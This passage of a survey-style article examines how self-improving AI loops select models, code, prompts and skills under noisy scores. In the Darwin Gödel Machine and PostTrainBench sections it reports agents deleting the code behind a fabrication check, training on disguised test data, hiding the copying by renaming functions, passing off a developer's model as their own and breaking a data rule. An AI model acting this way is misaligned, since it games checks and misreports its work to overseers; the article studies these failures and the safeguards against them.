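A σ of 0.5 is roughly right if exactly one of the two models is correct on a quarter of the questions. If that fraction is unknown, the safe value for right-or-wrong scoring is 1, which requires four times as many questions for the same guarantee. The guarantees are upper limits on risk. If the errors were normally distributed, the actual risk of keeping a useless update in the first row would be under 0.1% with fresh questions.

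Removing the factor K has limited value because the bound falls exponentially with the number of questions, so adding questions can offset K. In the first row, about 1,460 screening questions would lower the bound for reuse to the same 0.67%. Fresh questions matter more when developers alter the favourite after screening, since its old score then belongs to a different model. They also matter when later candidates depend on earlier results from the same questions, because the formula for reuse assumes that all the candidates existed before the test.

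### EvoHeir: keeping the solutions without the weights

In population-based training, a run that copies another run's weights loses everything it had learned. EvoHeir, the full system that Yang and colleagues built around HeirCommit, treats inheriting a model's weights and inheriting its experience (the worked solutions it has produced) as separate decisions, so it can keep experience from rejected models.

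1. Two copies of the incumbent train separately, each on 64 questions.
2. A screening test of 16 questions compares both copies with the incumbent. The best of the three becomes the recipient.
3. The recipient attempts problems for which EvoHeir has stored solutions, some from this round and some from an archive of up to 256. It then trains briefly to solve those it failed and to keep its behaviour on those it solved.
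4. HeirCommit compares the result with the incumbent on 32 fresh questions. Solutions that pass a quality check enter the archive whether or not the gate accepts the model.

The third step, which Yang and colleagues call Recovery, uses two copies of the recipient, a frozen teacher and a student. On a failed problem, the teacher receives a stored solution while the student receives only the problem, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. On a solved problem, neither receives a solution, so matching the teacher keeps the student close to its previous behaviour.

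In one case, a recipient gave x = 0 as the solution to √(x + 9) = √x + 1. A solution from an earlier round had the correct answer, 16, although the gate had rejected that round's updated model. After Recovery, the recipient could solve the equation without help. But it scored slightly lower than the incumbent on the confirmation questions, so the gate rejected this model too.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models that performed worse than the incumbent, and solutions from eight of them still improved the recipient. The training method also mattered. With ordinary fine-tuning on 64 of the solutions, the recipient lost more correct answers than it gained, for a net loss of 0.5 points, while Recovery produced a gain of 1.4 points from the same 64.

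### Ten rounds against Agent0 and R-Zero

The main comparison ran each method for ten rounds on four models, three times each. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Agent0 | EvoHeir without Recovery | EvoHeir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.81 | 28.79 | 30.01 | 30.29 | 31.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.06 | 32.65 | 34.11 | 34.35 | 36.51 |
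| OLMo-3-7B | 19.92 | 21.73 | 23.35 | 23.50 | 24.94 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 43.77 | 45.11 | 46.66 | 46.53 | 47.21 |

EvoHeir did best on all four, beating Agent0 by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Its lead on five general-reasoning benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.4 points. Standard deviations between runs were 0.4 to 0.7 points in mathematics, so the lead on Gemma is uncertain.

Without Recovery, EvoHeir is an R-Zero-style loop with two branches, a screening test and the gate. This version beat R-Zero by 1.4 to 1.8 points but was level with Agent0, so most of EvoHeir's lead over Agent0 depends on Recovery. The comparison doesn't include Agent0 with HeirCommit added, which would show more directly how much the gate helps a strong system over many rounds.

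The confirmation step still matters once Recovery is in place. When Yang and colleagues removed it from the full system on Qwen3-4B, the mathematics average fell by 2.0 points, a larger drop than the same change caused without Recovery. The standard deviation between runs also roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.13, as one would expect if the system occasionally kept a bad update.

EvoHeir uses about 24% more compute than plain training, by the paper's own accounting. Yang and colleagues also compared methods given equal compute. EvoHeir came first when each method had at least EvoHeir's normal budget, but last when each had only 80% of it, because the extra tests left too little compute for training.

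R-Zero's performance after ten rounds depends heavily on the set-up. It finished 3.0 points above Qwen3-4B in the HeirCommit experiments but 11.6 points below the same starting model in *Questioning the Questions*, which used different benchmarks and training settings. In the latter paper, Li and colleagues prevented the decline by improving the questions. They taught the Solver to recognise invalid questions and penalised repeated types. After ten rounds, the model was 5.8 points above its starting level, without any test of updates before keeping them. However, they needed a stronger outside model to label the examples that first taught the Solver to recognise invalid questions.

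### A small test with answers from the incumbent

The ten-round runs did not use the theorem's guarantee. Yang and colleagues set the margin to zero, which makes the bound 100%, because they wanted the gate to accept small improvements. A useful margin would have been impractical with 32 questions, since an update would have to beat the incumbent by 43 points to limit the risk to 5% with the safe value of σ. Reducing that margin to 2 points at the same risk would take about 15,000 questions.

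A zero-margin test of this size mainly catches large failures. Each model answers every question four times. Suppose the difference between the two models' average scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. An update that makes the model 2 points worse then passes about 35% of the time, one that makes it 2 points better passes about 65% of the time, and one that makes it 10 points worse passes only about 3% of the time. Rejecting large failures may be enough to explain the benefit if a few very bad updates cause most of the harm.

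Another weakness is that the confirmation questions have no verified answers. The incumbent answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label if at least 70% of the usable answers agree. The gate therefore measures agreement with the answers the incumbent gives consistently, and an updated model loses points when it corrects one of the incumbent's consistent mistakes. The 70% rule also removes the questions the incumbent answers inconsistently, which may be the ones with the most to teach.

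Majority answers can also become less reliable as training continues. In *AERO* (2026), their accuracy had fallen to 35% by the fifth round. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports that the accuracy of its training questions fell from 68.5% to 43.6% despite an agreement filter. Both systems train on questions near the limit of the model's ability, so labels that require 70% agreement are probably more accurate. The ten-round results come from benchmarks with independent answers, so the measured gains do not depend on the incumbent's labels.

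All four models in the ten-round study are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer confident mistakes, but the differences between successive updates may also be smaller, which would require a longer confirmation test.

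## Agents that edit code: which version gets descendants

HeirCommit decides whether to keep a model's new weights. Other systems make the same kind of choice about code. A coding agent (a language model that can read, write and run programs) edits a program, and a selector decides which versions the agent should edit further. The program may be a script that trains another model, or it may be the agent's own tools and instructions.

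### autoresearch: keep the edit if the loss falls

The simplest of these loops is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), in which an agent tries to improve a short script that trains a small language model on one graphics processor.

1. The agent edits the script. It may change anything in it, including the architecture, the optimiser and the batch size.
2. It trains a model for five minutes.
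3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens.
4. If the loss is lower than before, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent is not allowed to change the files that prepare the data and measure the loss.

Every run has the same time limit, so the agent can compare any two edits, however different. But the limit rewards speed as well as learning. An edit that makes each training step 10% slower leaves the model with 9% fewer steps, and the edit has to make up for that loss within the five minutes. The project's own progress chart, which Garry's List describes, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept edits, one of which halved the batch size to fit in more steps. The New Guard ran 127 experiments on a laptop's graphics processor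 and found that only making the model faster helped. Karpathy accepts that the search finds the best model a particular machine can train in five minutes, and that results from different machines are therefore not comparable.

The gate also accepts an edit after a single run. If an agent tries 700 edits that only vary the result at random, and compares each run with the lowest loss so far, it will keep about six of them. With 83 edits, it would keep about four. Later edits must also beat any loss that was low by luck, so the agent may reject small but real improvements.

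Karpathy's larger trial provides some evidence that most of the gain was real. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent spent about two days on a model with 12 layers, tried roughly 700 edits and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied those 20 or so edits to a model with 24 layers. The time it needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Neither the larger model nor the longer run was used to select the edits, so the result shows that they help as a set, though some may contribute nothing. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

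A model that matches GPT-2 is very small, so these results don't show whether the edits would help a frontier model. The leaderboard's rules, which Mintlify reproduces, at least require an improvement to work at several depths. In a related contest, entrants try to train a small GPT model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. *Prime Agent* (2026) notes that each record must hold on average over eight runs with different random seeds, which guards against luck. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. With only one run per candidate, random variation could easily have hidden a gain of 2% or produced a false one.

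Another option is to screen edits on cheaper hardware and test the winners again. An agent that SkyPilot gave 16 graphics processors adopted this method without being told to, trying ideas on the cheaper chips and retesting the best on faster ones. It took about 8 hours to reach the loss that a simulated one-at-a-time search reached in 72 hours, but used nearly twice as much processor time in total.

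Repeating tests under the same time limit can't correct errors caused by the limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop that accepts only edits that raise a time-limited score can still end up with a worse program. For example, suppose a program can solve 20 tasks but takes too long on all of them, so it scores 0. Each of ten edits then makes the program fast enough on one task but leaves it unable to solve another. The score rises from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve falls from 20 to 10. The paper recommends keeping the short limit for speed and occasionally testing again with a longer one. The longer intervals in population-based training address the same weakness.

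Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older methods such as neural architecture search were far less powerful. The critics have a point about selection, since autoresearch's gate is cruder than successive halving. The new part is the candidates, because an agent can read research papers and write code that no one put in the search space. So far, agents mostly recombine what they find. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that improved three public training recipes in a similar way. It reports that they combined known techniques but invented nothing as new as the original Transformer architecture.

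### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of weaker versions

autoresearch has one incumbent, so it can never return to an edit that looked bad at first and might have led somewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such versions. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used coding benchmarks instead. Their search starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite files.

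1. Draw a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

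Only about half of the children in the main run met the last condition. The language model inside the agent never changes, so a child inherits only code, whereas the learners of Xu and colleagues inherit weights. People can therefore read every inherited change and move the finished agent to a different language model.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has:

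weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

Each agent's chance is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In an archive of three agents, the formula gives these results.

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 14% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 73% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 13% |

The best agent has already had nine working children, so the search turns to the second best. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless it reaches a perfect score.

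### Gains and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix real problems in Python projects. Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
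| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive gained almost nothing, but it is a weak baseline. It always edits the latest working agent, whatever its score, so every later version inherits a bad edit. The version that always edits the best agent is a fairer baseline, and the full method with the archive beats it by 8 to 10 points. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows how the archive helped, since two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

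The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, and the winner scored 30.7%, down from 38.0% but still more than double the starting agent's score. The winner's 7-point drop is expected from selection optimism, because an agent chosen for its high score is likely to have been somewhat lucky on the tasks used to choose it.

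Only some of the gains carried over to other language models. The winner on SWE-bench had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the Polyglot winner, tested during its evolution with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by little more than a percentage point with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot winner seems more likely to have adapted to o3-mini's weaknesses.

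The method assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. The version in which the starting agent makes all the edits finished 10 or 11 points behind, which supports this assumption. However, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that the two versions being compared edit different agents along the way, so the comparison doesn't show that a later agent would improve the same starting point more than an earlier one would. The audit cites a direct test from another system, AIDE², in which an agent discovered by the search and one designed by people each improved the same starting program three times. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, so the test doesn't show which agent is better at improving programs.

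A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version without an archive and the one in which the starting agent makes all the edits cost about $10,000 each. The full method probably cost more partly because it produced more working agents, and only working agents go on to the longer tests.

### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected for accurate reporting of tool use rather than coding ability. Their agents sometimes made up the output of tools they had not run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add hidden markers to the log whenever it really ran a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool call. The score depended on how rarely this happened across three tasks.

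One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check had no markers to detect even though the agent still fabricated tool calls. Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately, partly by adding a step that removed fabricated calls from its output. A selector that used only the score would have favored the agent that disabled the check.

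Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But hiding them was not enough, because part of the detection system was in code the agents could edit. autoresearch avoids that weakness by putting its evaluation in a file the agent is not allowed to edit. *Infinity Machine* (2026) adds a second safeguard, which holds an edit for human review if it raises the score by more than 0.3. A sudden jump to a perfect score would probably trigger such a review, but a shortcut that raises the score a little at a time would not.

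### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: scoring the whole line

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weak agents but still prefers high scorers as parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They score its clade instead, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

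Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its children solved 48 of 120, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its children solved 66 of 120. A's own score is higher, at 50% against 40%. But A's clade (A and its children) solved 78 of 180 tasks, or 43%, while B's solved 90 of 180, or 50%, so B is the more promising parent. Pooling the results also makes the estimate less noisy, because it uses 180 attempts instead of 60.

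The search chooses a clade by Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random, given the clade's record so far, and picks the highest draw. A clade with few attempts has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sometimes picked even when its score isn't the highest. The search tests agents one task at a time, and mostly tests those that have done well. This gives good descendants more weight in the clade score and uses fewer attempts on poor ones. The search creates a new agent only when the number of attempts, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 attempts, there are about 55 agents, averaging 14 or 15 attempts each.

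To test the idea, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in finished searches and measured how well each method's selection score predicted that score. SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) both score an agent by its own benchmark results. In the weighted figures, predictions based on more attempts count more.

| Benchmark and weighting | Clade score | DGM | SICA |
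|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

The clade score was the best predictor in every row, though only narrowly in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid circularity. But each method produced its own tree, and some trees may be easier to predict than others. When an agent is new and has no descendants, its clade score is just the agent's own score, so the measure can identify a good lineage only after the search has produced descendants in it.

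*Beyond the Node* (2026) criticises the estimator for counting all descendants equally. After many edits, a descendant may have little in common with its ancestor, so the paper gives less weight to results from more distant descendants.

In the main comparison, each method started from the same agent and had up to 800 task attempts.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
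|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the new system leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. It also uses far fewer processor hours, by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. But the hours are for the same number of attempts, so the reduction probably comes mostly from the new system's processors creating and testing agents without waiting for one another. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that clades are the better criterion, and the correlations are stronger evidence for that.

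A longer search of 8,000 attempts used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winner on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people. All three agents used the same language model. The winner beat its ancestor by about 5 points on the new tasks and about 8 on the tasks used for selection.

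Both of these systems choose whole agents, so a useful edit is lost if the same agent also contains a harmful one. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) selects individual edits instead. Several children of one parent each try a different improvement, and the system then rebuilds the compatible ones into a single new agent. It checks that the code works but uses no benchmark scores. This removes the incentive to game a benchmark, but it also leaves no evidence that an edit helps.

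### PostTrainBench: agents that train a model and choose the checkpoint

In the two Gödel machines, a fixed program chooses among the agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the choice to the agent, which produces a set of trained weights. Each agent got a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The agent found its own data, wrote its own training code and submitted one checkpoint. The study paired four base models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

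The agents could run the benchmark as they worked. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming on HumanEval. Its first training attempt ran out of time, its second scored 28.7% on 150 problems, and its third scored 37.3%, so it submitted the third. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the agent chose its checkpoint using nearly the same questions that decided its final score. The rules forbade training on test questions but allowed using them to choose a checkpoint, which biases the results somewhat upward.

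The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. The agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions. Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for many purposes, while the agent trained the model only for this one.

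These scores from early 2026 are out of date. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was running newer models on the benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have raised scores by giving the agent a more structured way of working.

The agents often broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model judge read each run's code, and they gave any flagged run the untrained model's score. In an audit of the agents they added later, the judge raised 23 flags across five agents. Most were for training on test questions, which some agents had copied into files labelled as synthetic data. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed functions, which made the copying harder to spot. It also studied which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.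 After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's instruction-tuned model as its own work.

In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. More than four hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. The same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, whose questions are stored online under the label "train". Its 89% score on that test is therefore only as trustworthy as the judge that cleared the run, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can wrongly clear or wrongly flag a run.

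Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average, 21.6%, and no flags. A developer who chose between these two by average score would pick the one that broke the rules more often, even though its 1.6-point lead is no larger than the variation between runs.

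## Prompt and skill evolution: selection under noisy scores

The agents in PostTrainBench changed a model's weights. Many other systems leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the text an agent reads before it starts a task: its prompt, a written procedure called a skill, or notes from earlier tasks. Only that text carries over to the next round. The difference in quality between two versions of the text is often smaller than the variation in one version's score from test to test, so it is hard for a selector to tell which version is better.

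### Inheriting text instead of weights

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), evolves prompts.

1. Draw a parent prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Have a language model read the logs and rewrite the prompt to fix what went wrong.
3. Run the new prompt on the same batch. Discard it unless it beats its parent.
4. Score a prompt that passes on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

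GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, so a prompt with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it solves a task the others cannot. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses a simpler gate. A coding agent reads the logs and edits a skill file, and the edit stays if the validation score rises. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has no selector. After each task, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure and writes down lessons, and every lesson goes into the agent's memory.

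People can read an inherited prompt or skill and move it to a different model, as they can with the code that the Darwin Gödel Machine passes on. Finding a good one can also take few attempts. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. But a prompt or skill works only by changing how a fixed model responds, and the model's responses to the same text vary from one attempt to the next.

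### The Resolution Hypothesis

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that this variation is why such methods often stall. In their view, language models do produce better texts, but selectors fail to identify them. The paper defines a test's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise.

Their study covers seven methods. GEPA, SkillOpt-Lite, ReasoningBank and Trace2Skill evolve text, and the other three evolve the harness (the code and instructions around the model). The researchers used six models and four benchmarks, which cover household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). Not every method ran on every model, but each combination they tried got 8 or 16 independent evolution runs. They tested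 each run's final version 8 or 16 times on tasks it had not evolved on. In total, they did 1,030 evolution runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A published score usually comes from running a method once and testing the result once. Repeating the whole process would give a different score, and the variance has two parts:

variance of a score = σ² + τ²

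Here σ is the test noise, or how much the score varies when the same version retakes the same test. The other part, τ, is how much the true quality of the final version varies between independent runs of the method. Testing a version many times reduces the effect of σ but leaves τ unchanged.

Suppose one method is truly better than another by Δ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, each method needs about

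N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

runs. On Terminal-Bench, a typical single score has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so σ² + τ² is about 16.8. A difference of 3.4 points then takes 15.7 × 16.8 / 11.6, or about 23 runs per method.

Zeng and colleagues chose 3.4 points because it is the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor, across 171 results in nine papers. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over several runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of these leads. The last column shows how often the truly best of the four text methods comes first when each is run once.

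| Benchmark | Runs for 1.2 points | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Single run finds the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% |

A single comparison on Terminal-Bench is little better than a random guess, which would be right 25% of the time. Most of the variance is test noise, so if researchers tested each final version many times, about 3 runs per method would be enough instead of 23.

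Some methods may be more repeatable than these figures suggest. *RRSI* (2026) repeated each of its harness-evolution runs once, and the two results differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by at most 0.6 on eight other sets of tasks. Two runs are too few to measure variance, but such close agreement on all nine sets is unlikely to be chance. A few runs can also be enough to reveal a large difference. In *MedSkill-E2* (2026), three independent runs of a method for evolving medical skills solved 8, 10 and 10 more of 87 test tasks than a simpler rewriting method.

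### Better candidates exist

A selector matters only if language models sometimes write better skills. To test whether they do, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills from the logs of ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested every skill 16 times on ten other tasks. Attempts with a randomly chosen skill succeeded 49.2% of the time. Choosing the best of the 100 skills for each task raised the estimated success rate to 61.8%.

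Much of that rise comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. A simulation with 100 identical skills reached 58.4% by chance, so real differences between skills account for about 3.4 points of the rise. This is good evidence that better skills exist, though the gain is modest.

The paper also cites the best single skill, which averaged 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the mean. This is weaker evidence because the skills' averages ranged from 41.9% to 57.5%, about the spread expected from 100 identical skills if each average had a standard error of 3 points. A standard error of that size is plausible for 160 pass-or-fail attempts.

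### Selectors choose at random

For the next experiment, the researchers made another pool of 100 skills and tested them on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selector received one or two attempts per skill and task, and the remaining attempts measured how good the skill really was. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Selector | Picks the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% ± 1.9 |
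| SkillOpt-Lite's rule, two attempts | 48.6% ± 2.6 |
| GEPA's rule, two attempts | 48.6% ± 2.6 |
| Judge scoring each log alone | 45.4% ± 4.5 |
| Judge comparing two logs | 49.0% ± 2.2 |
| Judge diagnosing errors first | 46.9% ± 3.5 |

One attempt per skill gives a selector little information about which skill is better. Suppose skill A solves a task 60% of the time and skill B 50%. With one attempt each, only A succeeds 30% of the time and only B succeeds 20% of the time. They tie the other half of the time, so a selector that breaks ties with a coin toss picks A 55% of the time. With 16 attempts each, it would pick A about 72% of the time. Most skills in the pool probably differ by less than 10 points, so selection accuracy near 50% is about what one should expect from a single attempt, and a longer test could still do better.

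The judges' failure is more surprising, because they read the whole log of an attempt, which holds more information than a pass or fail result. However, they did not know whether the attempt had succeeded. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors add to the noise in the attempt. Judges also have known biases. But all three judges were the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with different instructions, so a stronger model might do better.

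### Recorded gains that vanish

An evolution run makes such a choice in every round. Zeng and colleagues retested every version kept in runs of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, with eight runs for each method with each of two models. During evolution, each version had made one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks, so each task was worth 5.6 points. The runs had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when the versions were retested with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

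The gains vanished on the retest because the selector had kept versions whose attempts happened to go well. Overfitting to the 18 tasks can't explain the loss, since the retest used the same tasks. These accidental choices also accumulated differently in each independent run. All the runs started from the same text, but by the last round the standard deviation of their true quality was 2 to 5 points.

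Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, reached a similar result with other models and mostly other benchmarks. Sixteen skills evolved by three methods, including GEPA, scored on average 0.1 points higher than the hand-written skill they started from. The researchers calculated that a gate based on one test would accept an exact copy of the current skill 24–41% of the time.

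The evolved skills consistently got longer. With one of the two models, 58 of 59 edits added text, and half of the added rules required the agent to check its work. The agents followed these rules by taking extra steps, and over all sixteen skills they read about 16% more text per task. Rejected edits added about as much reading as accepted ones, so selection did not cause the increase. The model that wrote the edits tended to add rules, and the gate did not penalize the added text because it scored only success.

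### Why the largest gains survived

Noise cannot explain every reported gain. Shen and colleagues, for example, raised GPT-5.5's score on SpreadsheetBench from 37.4% to 79.7%. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, using three models. For each gain, they picked the instruction in the evolved text that seemed most responsible, rewrote it as a single rule and added only that rule to the original prompt. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where evolution had gained more than 3 points, the rule reproduced a median of 90% of the gain.

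Most of these rules took advantage of an evaluation shortcut:

- SpreadsheetBench's released grader did not recalculate formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The rule told the agent to write computed values instead. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% without the rule, 62.5% with it and 64.6% after full evolution.
- In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, some questions offered an option stating that a stronger result could be proven. It appeared in 85 of 177 questions and was correct every time.
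- The grader for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accepted only a bare whole number. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5% at first and 69.3% once a rule told it how to format its answers. With a grader that recognised equivalent answers, it scored 80.3% without any rule.

When the researchers repaired the graders and scored the same texts again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

A selector can find these shortcuts because they affect so many tasks at once. For example, the spreadsheet rule raised scores by about 30 points under the faulty grader, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs that the paper describes for GPT-5.4 nano found it. Under the repaired grader, the rule still added about 6 points because the software that recalculates formulas doesn't support some functions. But that is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and just 2 of 12 newly evolved versions kept the rule.

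Large, real improvements can pass in the same way. On ALFWorld, two harness methods gained 16 to 32 points for two of the models, mostly because the original agent remembered only its last two steps and the evolved ones remembered more. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several articles, GEPA kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because its prompts helped the model find more of the relevant articles. The audit is limited because the researchers chose each rule after reading the evolved texts. The audit shows that one rule was enough for most of the gain, but the rest of the text could still have some value.

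Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, give an example of a grader's quirk becoming a lesson. Their program identified the correct actor but answered "Michael J. Fox", while the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". The system recorded this as a failure to use the right form of a name and wrote new training questions about when to give a full name. They also found that questions generated by their system improved reinforcement learning on a model's weights by 4 to 8 points, so a lesson of this kind could pass from a prompt into the weights.

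### Where the hypothesis may not apply

Zeng and colleagues tested individual candidates only on Terminal-Bench, where noise is unusually high, so selectors may do better than chance elsewhere. All seven methods also keep the weights frozen. Training the weights can change a model's behaviour much more than adding a paragraph to its prompt, which would make good and bad candidates easier to tell apart.

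They also contrast their results with those of searches that evolve a program to solve the task itself. Such a program often gets the same score every time it runs, so even a tiny improvement is visible. These searches have made steady progress on code for graphics processors, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on Atari games. This progress fits the hypothesis, although the study did not test it on such programs. An exact score removes only the test noise, so a program can still exploit a faulty grader or fit the particular cases in the test.

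### More attempts and finer measurements

The most obvious remedy is to test each candidate more often. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 attempts per validation task instead of one, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. Across 16 runs, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's from 64.8% to 72.7%. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the method of writing candidates stayed the same and only the precision of selection changed.

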